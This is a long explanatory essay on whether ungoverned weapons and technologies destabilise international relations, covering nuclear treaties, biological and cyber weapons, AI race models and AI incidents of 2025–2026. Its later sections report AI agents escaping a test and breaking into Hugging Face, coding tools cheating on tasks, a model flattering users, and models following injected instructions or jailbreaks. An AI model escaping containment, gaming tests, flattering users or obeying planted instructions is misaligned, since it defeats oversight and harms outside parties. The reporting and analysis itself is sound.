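One school of thought, associated with the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, credits deterrence for the absence of a superpower war. If each side can destroy the other even after being attacked, neither gains by striking first, with or without a treaty. Before missile submarines, a surprise attack might have destroyed most of the enemy's weapons. A government then was in a position like that of the government in the earlier example, which values peace at 0, striking first at −50 and being struck first at −100, and attacks if it thinks a rival attack more likely than not. Once submarines made retaliation almost certain, striking first became nearly as disastrous as being struck. If striking first is valued at −95, the government would need to be 95 percent sure that an attack was coming before it struck.

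Supporters of arms control reply that the numbers depend on what each side builds and on what it believes about the other. If one side could build a shield that stopped most of the retaliation, F might rise to −40, and the threshold would drop to 40 percent. The 1972 treaty on missile defence protected deterrence by blocking such shields. Data exchanges and inspections also give each government a reason to think the rival isn't preparing an attack. On this view, treaties and deterrence work together, so it makes little sense to ask which one kept the peace.

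The effects of deterrence and treaties are hard to separate. The superpowers had fewer crises after 1962, but by then their weapons were safer, tensions over Berlin had eased and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both sides. Dangerous moments still occurred under the treaties, notably in 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported American missiles and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. Luck may also explain much of the outcome. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 percent in every year since the first Soviet test in 1949, the world would still have had about a 46 percent chance of reaching 2026 without one (0.99<sup>77</sup> ≈ 0.46). The absence of nuclear war is therefore compatible with a dangerous level of risk, whether deterrence or treaties limited that risk.

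### The end of New START

The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* says this left the two countries without a treaty cap for the first time since 1972. That is only roughly true, because the 1972 freeze on missile launchers expired in 1977 and the US Senate never ratified the treaty that was meant to replace it. Both governments still kept broadly to the agreed numbers until the United States abandoned them in 1986, and binding limits on long-range weapons returned only in 1994.

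Restraint of this kind seemed possible again in 2026. Russia had offered to observe New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump called this a good idea but said he wanted a better treaty, and he gave no formal answer before New START expired. A few days later, Russia's foreign minister told parliament that his country would stay within the limits only as long as the United States did, as Liang reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (2026).

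The final years of New START partly tested whether limits on nuclear weapons can hold without inspections. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and stopped sending data, and the United States then withheld its own. American officials still found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits, though they thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024. Both countries had planned their forces around the treaty's limits, and a large increase would have cost them money and invited a response. This suggests that self-interest can keep countries within a limit for some time after inspections stop.

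The treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear arms has expired, and both countries could expand their deployed forces. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could double the 400 warheads on its land-based missiles and realistically add 400 to 500 on submarines, while bombers could take on hundreds of weapons within days or weeks. Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles. If both countries loaded everything they could, their deployed forces might nearly double. Each must now guess more about what the other is doing, and an expert quoted in ABC News' *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China* (2026) expects knowledge of Russian forces to become steadily less precise.

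By June, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute thought that the United States and Russia were both likely to deploy more warheads (SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026)). But it reports that supporters of a larger American force point to China, which has about 620 warheads and is adding them faster than any other country. New START never covered China, which was already expanding its arsenal while the treaty was in force. An American build-up could therefore be a response to China's unregulated arsenal rather than a result of losing limits on Russia.

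A Russian build-up with no American one before it would be clearer evidence that the treaty had held Russia back. If both countries stay below 1,550 for several years, they would probably have shown the same restraint without the treaty. Diplomacy has so far done little to settle which will happen. On 19 November, Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin declared that nobody should ever fight a nuclear war and promised to discuss nuclear risks, but they set no date and announced no arms control talks (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)).

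### A biological ban without inspectors

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. It bans member states from developing, making or keeping such weapons. The convention took effect in 1975 without inspectors. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto.

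Trager explains that some powerful countries thought biological weapons less effective than others they already had, so they worried less about cheating. The later convention on chemical weapons, which armed forces considered more useful on the battlefield, does provide for monitoring. The countries that worried less about cheating underestimated how attractive it becomes, even for a modest military gain, when there is almost no chance of detection.

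The Soviet Union was one of the three states that kept the official text of the Biological Weapons Convention, but it violated the treaty from the beginning. Around the time it signed, it expanded its weapons programme through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug company and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Its scientists worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979, anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, an explanation that some leading Western scientists found plausible for years.

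Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992. An American team then mapped where the Sverdlovsk victims had been on the day of the leak and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. For about seventeen years after the ban took effect, a state had violated it by running the largest biological weapons programme in history, and no other state had been able to prove this. Nearly every major power had signed the ban, but biological weapons stayed ungoverned because no authority enforced it.

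The hidden programme did not lead to a crisis, because other governments were unsure it existed. But neither side could check its accusations against the other, and this damaged relations. The United States was right to suspect a military accident at Sverdlovsk. In 1981, it also accused the Soviet Union and its allies of spraying a toxin, "yellow rain", over villages in Southeast Asia. Independent scientists later found that samples of the supposed weapon were largely bee droppings. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, recalled believing that the Americans had secretly kept their own programme, which made the Soviet one seem like self-defence.

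Biological weapons also featured in the American case for invading Iraq in 2003. Secretary of State Colin Powell wrongly told the Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making them. This is weak evidence that verification would have prevented the war, because UN inspectors were in Iraq at the time and the United States invaded anyway. In 2022, Russia used the convention's complaint procedure for the first time, to allege that American-supported laboratories in Ukraine were doing military work. Russia and China voted for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten Council members abstained. With no trusted inspectors to settle the question, Russia kept repeating the accusation.

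Trager thinks the convention still matters. In recent years only Syria has claimed to have biological weapons, and a scientist who worked on them could not admit it to colleagues. Some leaders have been willing to shock their enemies and their own people, so Trager suspects that armies would have used these weapons more often without the ban. This is plausible, though states had other reasons to avoid using them. Germs are slow and unpredictable, and they can infect the army that releases them.

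### Cyber attacks and the missing escalation

Computer attacks are the strongest evidence against the causal claim, because they have caused plenty of cross-border harm under weak rules but almost no wars. In 2010, security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a program that had changed the speed of centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant while showing operators normal readings. It probably wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has admitted responsibility. Iran did not respond with missiles, but American officials blame Iranian hackers for later attacks on American banks' websites and a 2012 attack that wiped about 30,000 computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco.

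In June 2017, Russian military intelligence planted a destructive program, NotPetya, in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It spread within hours to companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The White House estimated the damage at $10 billion. Bombs that did this much damage to companies in allied countries would almost certainly have started a military crisis. The United States and its allies publicly blamed Russia, and the US government imposed sanctions and later charged six Russian officers.

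States did have some rules for cyberspace. In 2015, a group of government experts at the UN confirmed that international law applies there and recommended eleven voluntary norms. These include not damaging another country's critical infrastructure, not letting others launch attacks from one's own territory and helping states that ask for assistance (Kavanagh, *New Tech, New Threats, and New Governance Challenges*, 2019). On 23 December 2015, the General Assembly called on members to follow the norms. The same day, hackers whom Ukraine and the United States link to Russia cut off electricity to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers. The next group of experts failed to agree on a report in 2017, mainly because of disputes over international law, and in 2018 the General Assembly set up two competing forums. Both reaffirmed the norms in 2021, but no one enforces them.

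In *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict between Rival Antagonists*, Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness (2014) tested whether fears of cyber war were justified, using public reports of attacks between 126 pairs of rival states from 2001 to 2011. Only 20 pairs, about 16 percent, had attacked each other's computers. The 110 incidents they found belonged to 45 disputes and were mostly minor. In a second study, they used weekly records of diplomatic and military events to see whether relations deteriorated after an incident. Most kinds of incident had no clear effect. Attacks that flood a website with traffic were an exception, perhaps because the public notices them. Public reports leave out secret operations, but they would probably have included any that led to open military retaliation.

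In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested whether the means of an attack affects public support for retaliation, apart from the damage it does. In a survey experiment, they described attacks on the United States to American respondents, varying the means and the damage separately. Respondents were less willing to support military retaliation for a cyber attack than for a conventional attack with similar effects. However, the public does not decide on war, and people may react differently to a real attack than to one described in a survey.

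In war games, military officers and officials have also been cautious about using cyber weapons. Schneider studied six games held at the US Naval War College between 2011 and 2016. In five of them, players launched offensive cyber operations only after conventional weapons had caused destruction. They were more willing to put nuclear forces on alert than to start with a cyber attack, because they thought a cyber attack might escalate the conflict. Players who suffered cyber attacks rarely responded with force.

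Governments also use computer attacks as an alternative to violence. After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, Trump called off air strikes, and the United States reportedly attacked Iranian military computers instead. An attacker can deny involvement, and a victim can pretend to believe the denial if it does not want to fight. Israel did respond with force in May 2019, when its air force bombed a building in Gaza from which it said Hamas was conducting cyber attacks, but Israel and Hamas were already exchanging fire. Hacking alone came closer to causing a crisis in 2022, when Albania broke off diplomatic relations with Iran over an attack on Albanian government systems.

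Harm short of war has been severe, which is a good reason to want better rules but does not establish international instability. Critics of the reassuring view have a stronger argument in arms racing. Dozens of states have set up military cyber units, and since 2018 the United States has had a policy of operating inside foreign networks to disrupt attacks before they arrive. Rivals can easily mistake such intrusions for preparation for war.

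The record may also be too short and too mild to predict the future. No known cyber attack has directly killed large numbers of people. When Ryan Shandler and colleagues (2021) showed people in the United States, Britain and Israel news reports of cyber terrorism, reports of a deadly attack produced much stronger support for retaliation than reports of one that did only economic damage. The restraint in the incident data may therefore depend on the absence of deaths. AI models that find and exploit software flaws could also let more people carry out damaging attacks.

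An intrusion into nuclear command systems would be especially dangerous, because a government that feared losing control of its weapons might use them early. In a later war game with 580 players, Schneider and two colleagues gave some teams a secret way to disable a rival's nuclear command network, and most of those teams used it. Twenty-five years of cyber incidents have had limited effects, but one such case would be enough to change that record, and the record is weak evidence of how often such a case might happen.

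### How the three compare

| Weapon and period | How strong were the rules? | Could states verify them? | What conflict followed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 1945–62 | Almost none | Hardly, before satellites | Repeated crises, one of them close to nuclear war, and a fast arms race |
| Nuclear, 1972–2026 | Binding or informally observed limits for most of the period | Mostly, by satellite and later also by inspection | Fewer superpower crises; warheads rose until 1986, then fell |
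| Biological, since 1975 | Complete ban | No | A secret Soviet build-up, unresolved accusations and part of the case for the Iraq War |
| Cyber, since 2015 | Voluntary norms | Not in advance, though investigators can often identify attackers later | Constant attacks and heavy damage, but very little military escalation |

The stakes explain the amount of conflict better than the strength of the rules does. Cyber attacks have had weaker rules than biological weapons and far more victims, yet neither has produced anything like the Cuban missile crisis. Nuclear weapons threatened each superpower's survival, so a hidden deployment could justify the risk of war, whereas a government can recover from a wiped computer network and retaliate without killing anyone. A lack of rules seems most dangerous when a state could suffer a decisive loss before it has time to respond.

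Verification also made more difference than legal form. The Biological Weapons Convention was binding, but without verification it gave its members very little assurance. The American–Soviet launcher limits were not in force after 1977, but both governments could count each other's silos by satellite, and they broadly kept to the limits for another nine years.

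## Does competition without common rules make AI development less safe?

Governments ran the nuclear programmes of the Cold War and mainly feared each other's arsenals. Private companies build most frontier AI, and they also compete for customers, investors and staff. Many advocates of common rules think this commercial race makes developers less careful than the developers themselves would like to be, and that rivalry between states makes the race harder to slow.

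A race to the bottom among developers has much the same cause as the externalities between countries. A developer that tests a model for another three months bears all the losses from the delay but gets only part of the benefit. If a rival skips the tests, the careful developer falls behind and is still exposed to the risk from the rival's model.

A government can stop such a race at home by requiring the same tests of everyone, but it may then worry that its companies will lose to foreign ones. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, describes how this worry has shaped policy. In January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI because he thought its safeguards threatened American technological leadership. In May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI rules, which supporters said the country needed to avoid losing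 to China, but the ban never became law. China's government dropped a general licensing requirement from its draft rules on generative AI in 2023, though it kept its content controls and security assessments. It does not publish its deliberations, so Abiri has to infer its motives from public statements.

Competition can also improve safety when customers can judge it and will pay for it, as they do with airlines. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the company has tried to start a "race to the top", in which AI developers compete on safety. Competing on safety is harder when the danger is a rare disaster, because customers cannot easily compare the risks and most of the victims might not be customers.

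### A race between two developers

The numbers in this example are invented. Two developers compete for a prize worth 100. In a disaster, each loses L and neither gets the prize. If both are careful, they are equally likely to win and the chance of disaster is 2 percent. If only one is fast, it wins 80 percent of the races that don't end in disaster, but the chance of disaster rises to 10 percent. If both are fast, they are again equally likely to win, and the chance of disaster is 20 percent.

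With L at 100, each developer can expect 0.98 × 50 − 0.02 × 100 = 47 if both are careful. The same calculation gives the other payoffs.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 47 | 8 |
| Developer is fast | 62 | 20 |

Each developer does better by choosing speed, whatever its rival does. It gets 62 instead of 47 if the rival doesn't choose speed, and 20 instead of 8 if the rival does. Both therefore choose speed and end up with 20 each instead of 47, and with ten times the risk of disaster. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a term that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied to the American AI companies.

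The result depends on L. Against a careful rival, care is worth 49 − 0.02L and speed is worth 72 − 0.1L, so care is better once L exceeds 287.5. Against a fast rival, care is worth 18 − 0.1L and speed is worth 40 − 0.2L, so care is better once L exceeds 220. A developer that puts L above 287.5 should therefore be careful whatever its rival does, even without rules. Between 220 and 287.5, each developer wants to be the only fast one, but does better by being careful if its rival is fast.

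Nobody knows the true value of L, so the outcome depends on what developers believe about the danger. Suppose one developer estimates L at 300 and the other estimates it at 100. The more worried developer stays careful and expects a payoff of −12, while its rival races and expects 62. The less worried developer will probably win, and its choice to race raises the risk for both.

Convincing evidence of danger could therefore slow a race even without new rules, but only if both developers believed it. A common rule can work without that agreement. With L at 100, a developer never gains more than 15 by choosing speed, so an expected penalty above 15 would make care the better choice for both. Rules may be worthwhile even if developers judge L correctly, because L covers only their own losses, not anyone else's.

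### What the formal models find

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models a race between n teams to build AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

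A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much skill matters. If μ is large, differences in skill usually decide the race and a team gains little by cutting corners.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of finishing first by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster for nothing. The gain and the loss balance when

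s = μ / (e × n),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. Safety therefore falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them rises.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know their own capability, or everyone's. With μ at 2 and e at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
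| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous here because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. When every team's capability is public, the leader can maintain a safety level of at most Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team and e is the enmity between teams. Above that level, the second team would find it worthwhile to cut corners and overtake. Halving the enmity reduces the two-team risks from 33 to 19 percent and from 42 to 23 percent.

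Adding teams can make disaster less likely. If each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, only weak teams take safety risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many rivals. With μ at 5 and e at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3 percent with two teams to about 1.3 percent with five.

In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers effectively didn't know their own capabilities, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Developers now publish test scores, so the race has moved towards the more dangerous cases in the table, although companies can still hide what their unreleased models can do. Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race leaves out the option of waiting until the technology is safer.

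*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) includes that option in a model of two states racing to deploy a technology. Each state's knowledge grows by chance over time, through three levels. In every period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. At the highest level, the technology is safe. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by e, which is always less than 1, so both states would rather lose than have a disaster.

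In this model, a close race can be safer or more dangerous than one with a clear leader. The state that is behind waits if enmity is moderate or if it has little chance of winning even by cutting corners. The risk then rises if it catches up. But if enmity is high and its weaker technology has a good chance of success, it cuts corners. Catching up then makes it more careful, because it can get the same performance more safely. The most dangerous rival is therefore hostile and behind, but still close enough to win by taking a risk.

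Stafford and colleagues also found that safety research can make a disaster more likely by encouraging states to deploy their most powerful technology. In one of their examples, with enmity at 0.3, both states always deploy it if the risk of a disaster each time is below about 17 percent, but both can hold back until they know more if the risk is above about 20 percent. Research that cuts the risk from just above 20 percent to just below 17 percent can therefore raise the overall chance of a disaster. Further improvements reduce the danger, since both states are deploying anyway.

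These results also hold with three or more states. Stafford and colleagues suspect that more rivals would weaken restraint between two evenly matched leaders, because each would have less hope of being first to reach technology that is both safe and effective. In the model, each state sees how much the other knows. The researchers expect greater openness in the real world to have mixed effects. It could calm a hostile state by helping it catch up, but it could also make a state with no chance of winning willing to gamble.

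The two models give different results for close races, so neither justifies a general policy of widening or narrowing the gap between the United States and China. In both, more enmity never makes a race safer. Rivals may also be able to bargain. In *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), the state that is behind promises not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Whether both sides keep such a bargain depends partly on the size of the gap between them. All three papers are theoretical, so they show what competition could do under certain assumptions but not how much it has affected real developers.

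### What developers have done and said

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, collected some of the evidence on real developers in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Developers' reports on new models usually described outside testing lasting a few days to a few weeks. Two years earlier, companies had sometimes held back a finished model for many months.

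Brundage accepts that testing became shorter partly because companies got better at it, but argues that better testing should have led them to fix more known problems before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users excessively, and widely used coding tools, including Anthropic's, sometimes cheated on programming tasks. This is reasonable evidence of haste, but a few visible failures cannot show how much of it came from competition. Developers may also have released flawed models because nobody knew how to fix them.

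AI companies' written policies are more direct evidence. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said they might relax their safeguards if rivals relaxed theirs. The companies evidently expected competition to affect their standards, and if one relaxed its safeguards, the others could follow. A common minimum standard would make that less likely.

On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The employees thought their companies might soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They wrote that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government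 to support international work on the tools that a slowdown would require. They did not ask for a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company had helped shape the letter's wording. Axios reports that Altman also said OpenAI had paused its own model training that month, after its AI agents escaped a test and broke into other companies' systems. Anthropic had already kept its Mythos model from general release in the spring. A single company can therefore hold back despite competition, at least briefly and after a scare.

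Amodei signed the letter and went further in September, calling on companies to improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had begun to help build its successors. The other was the OpenAI break-in, because a more capable group of agents could do far more damage. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei thinks even an extra year or two of safety research before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the danger.

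Amodei's plan starts with outside evaluators who would work inside each company with the same access as employees. Altman promised to admit evaluators too. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that this last stage might include a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. Amodei thinks companies would need government support for some kinds of coordination, because the law makes it difficult for competitors to agree to slow down.

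The main sponsors of the three strongest state laws on frontier AI also concluded that existing rules were not enough. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they wrote that coordinated efforts to slow development were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

These statements are good evidence that people inside the industry feel the pressure the models describe, but weaker evidence of its effect on safety. Executives have an interest in making their products sound powerful and in blaming rivals for risks they themselves have chosen to take. A joint slowdown could also protect today's leading companies from newcomers. But the letter came from more than a thousand employees, many of whom would presumably lose money if growth slowed.

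### Would regulation forfeit the race?

Many American politicians and companies have argued that safety rules would help China win. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, without burdening developers with European-style regulation. Amodei told the Senate in 2023 that a pause in American development would only hand power to adversaries.

Abiri argues that giving up rules for speed makes sense only if a lead lasts, rules slow developers substantially, and getting ahead adds more to a country's security than unsafe development takes away.

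Abiri's best evidence is that leads in AI don't last long. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI as China. Ideas spread through published models, theft and researchers who change jobs, and training costs fall quickly. If a rival can catch up within months, a country that drops its safeguards gets a brief advantage but takes on risks that may be permanent.

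This evidence probably overstates how quickly leads disappear. Scores bunch together as models approach the maximum on a test. On MMLU, a general knowledge exam, the gap between the two countries shrank from 17.5 points to 0.3 in a year, partly because there was little room left to improve. Two countries with equally good models may also differ greatly in how many copies they can run, because that depends on chips. The figures end in February 2025, before AI was doing much of the work at leading companies. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's code.

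Abiri's claim that good rules can speed up innovation has less support, because most of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules. Those studies generally found small effects on competitiveness. AI models change much faster than cars or power stations, so a delay of a few months could matter more.

The case against regulation is most persuasive when a rule is burdensome and rivals ignore it. In the invented example, a careful developer facing a fast rival gets a payoff of 8 instead of 20, and the rival's chance of winning rises from 50 to 80 percent. The chance of disaster falls from 20 to 10 percent, but this would not reassure a government that considered the rival's victory almost as bad. A short lead might be enough to win if the leader could use its models to pull further ahead. Abiri accepts that the sacrifice could be rational if a year of superiority brought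 decisive benefits.

A lead can also allow a developer to be more cautious. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, when all capabilities are public, the leader's safety is proportional to its lead. A rule that applied only to the leader and halved its lead would also halve the level of safety it could maintain without tempting the second team to overtake. This is a serious argument for export controls and better protection against theft, and Amodei wants both so that China does not overtake the democracies during a slowdown.

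But the argument does not apply to rules that burden developers only slightly. Suppose both developers in the invented example are fast, and one government introduces a quick safety test. The test lowers its developer's chance of winning from 50 to 45 percent and the chance of disaster from 20 to 15 percent. The developer's payoff rises from 20 to about 23 (0.85 × 45 − 0.15 × 100 = 23.25), even though its rival does nothing. Most current American state laws require disclosure and incident reports, which should burden developers far less than a long delay. Such laws are therefore unlikely to make developers lose the race, whereas a long pause in one country could do so unless its rivals joined or were far behind.

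### From unsafe development to conflict

Less safe AI development leads to international instability only through harm to other countries or suspicion of a rival, the two routes described earlier. A disaster could do terrible damage in one country without making war more likely.

Brundage expects fierce competition to make both kinds of danger more likely. One possibility is a "flash war", in which automated military systems react to each other so quickly that fighting escalates before people can intervene. Hotlines might be too slow to stop it. In 2025, Brundage knew of no public evidence that governments had done much to prepare. No such war has happened, and the forecast assumes that armed forces will hand important decisions to machines for fear of losing to a faster rival.

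Sarah Kreps, who co-wrote the survey experiment on cyber attacks, argues in the same volume that rapid progress could be more stable than slow progress. Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is a long period in which governments know that transformative AI is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are, and so may assume the worst. Faster progress would shorten this period, provided governments could track that progress through signs such as published test results and developers' use of computing power. Advanced AI might also help leaders predict how an opponent would react in a crisis.

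This partly conflicts with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowing rivals' capabilities usually makes a race more dangerous. The two arguments concern different dangers, since openness could reduce the suspicion that leads to war while giving developers in a close race more reason to cut corners. A government would need some limit on corner-cutting to reduce suspicion without adding to that risk. Competition can also discourage openness, just as it discourages safety. Kreps acknowledges that a state that reveals its progress while its rival hides may put itself at a disadvantage.

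## Can harm from AI developed in one country set off disputes with others?

Harm abroad leads to a dispute only if the affected country's government blames someone for it and responds in a way that worsens relations. The incidents of 2025 and 2026 are good evidence of AI-related harm, but governments often blamed someone other than the developer, and the angriest exchanges were about access and competition rather than safety.

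### Spies and propagandists

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using its coding tool to break into computer networks. The company was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored them. The hackers targeted about thirty organizations around the world, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a few. Anthropic estimated that its model did 80 to 90 percent of the work.

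In February 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned users, apparently from China, who had generated Spanish-language articles criticising the United States and placed them in Latin American news outlets as part of an influence operation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, propaganda, surveillance and biological misuse. The companies found these cases on their own systems and chose to publish them, so nobody knows how many they missed.

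The espionage victims had reason to complain to Beijing, although the model came from California. Governments seldom blame a toolmaker when a rival's intelligence service has used the tool. This is therefore an old kind of dispute about spying, though AI makes the spying cheaper. Better American rules would help only if they stopped foreign intelligence services from getting around a model's safeguards.

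A government also needs some confidence that it has found the culprit. Suppose it gains D by punishing the right party and loses M by punishing the wrong one, and q is the chance that its suspect is guilty. Retaliation is worthwhile once

q > M / (D + M).

If M is 70 and D is 30, the government should be 70 percent sure who attacked before retaliating. If an attack kills many people and the pressure to respond raises D to 210, it needs to be only 25 percent sure. Uncertainty about the attacker may therefore prevent retaliation after data theft but not after an attack with many deaths.

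### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though nobody had ordered the attack. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computers and had switched off many of their safeguards. The independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating with one another and that about 700 joined the attack.

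Hugging Face has French founders and offices in both New York and Paris, so the break-in could have become a transatlantic dispute. The main official response came from the United States, where California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging inadequate safeguards. A victim with a base in the developer's country can sue there, which gives other governments less reason to step in.

The agents did no serious harm, according to a column in Business Standard, an Indian newspaper. The column compares the episode to the unproven theory that Covid-19 escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. That comparison also suggests how a worse accident might affect relations between states. In April 2020, Australia called for an independent inquiry into the origins of the pandemic. China soon imposed tariffs of about 80 percent on Australian barley and restricted other Australian imports. Beijing cited trade violations,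 but most observers saw the measures as retaliation. Relations took years to recover, even though nobody had proved that there had been an accident. Neither country came close to using force.

### Mythos and the European "kill switch"

In April 2026, Anthropic kept its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release. The model could reportedly exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave infrastructure operators access and promised $100 million to help them repair their systems. Just Security noted that unauthorised users had reportedly gained access within weeks. Countries everywhere depend on the same software, so a leak could have harmed people whose governments had no say in how Anthropic protected the model.

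The sharpest European reaction came two months later, when the US government restricted foreign access to new AI models. Fried recounts the episode in *Who Governs the Machine?*, a report for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. On 9 June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 and a more restricted public version called Fable 5. Three days later, the government ordered the company to block access for all foreign nationals, including its own non-American employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. A French government advisory council said the long-feared "kill switch" had become real. The US government lifted the order within weeks, reportedly after Anthropic agreed to strengthen safeguards and give it early access to future models.

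Europeans were objecting to American control, not to a lack of it. The United States had acted alone to prevent a danger and had offended its allies, as it did with the earlier proposal to make cloud companies report on foreign customers. The allies did lack a common rule on when one of them may cut off the others, and someone could cite this as evidence that missing rules cause instability. But if "ungoverned" covers every matter on which allies have no agreement, almost any quarrel would count as evidence.

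### Worries about Chinese open-weight models

American officials' complaints about the models that Chinese companies publish for anyone to download include political bias and weak security. *US scrutinizes Chinese AI for ideological bias, memo shows* (Satter, July 2025) describes tests in which Chinese models were much more likely than American ones to follow Beijing's line, for example on disputed islands in the South China Sea. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as American ones to obey malicious instructions planted in their work. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, the DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

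These tests measured weaknesses rather than actual damage. Governments have so far responded with domestic restrictions. Italy blocked DeepSeek's app in early 2025 over privacy, and Australia banned it from government devices. Semafor reported that in July 2026, after a Chinese company announced another powerful open model, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked the US government to restrict the use of such models in the United States. Both had a commercial interest, since low-priced Chinese models compete with their own.

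Blame is especially hard to assign when a model's weights are public. An attacker can download the model, alter it and run it privately, so the developer has no record of its use. The victim may never learn which model the attacker used. Even if it does, it would have to show that stronger safeguards would have survived the alterations. American companies have also published open-weight models, so if the United States held China liable for every misuse of a Chinese one, it would risk setting a precedent that could be used against its own companies.

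### The quarrel over distillation

The most serious dispute between governments over AI development concerns distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, official documents and other records, reports that in 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A single expensive query can permanently improve a cheaper model, but distillation cannot copy everything the stronger model can do or remove the need for advanced chips.

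American suspicions became public in January 2025, when DeepSeek released a reasoning model that rivalled OpenAI's and reportedly cost about $6 million to train. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* describes what companies disclosed a year later. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, with MiniMax responsible for more than 13 million of them. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions, and Google reported similar attempts against its Gemini models.

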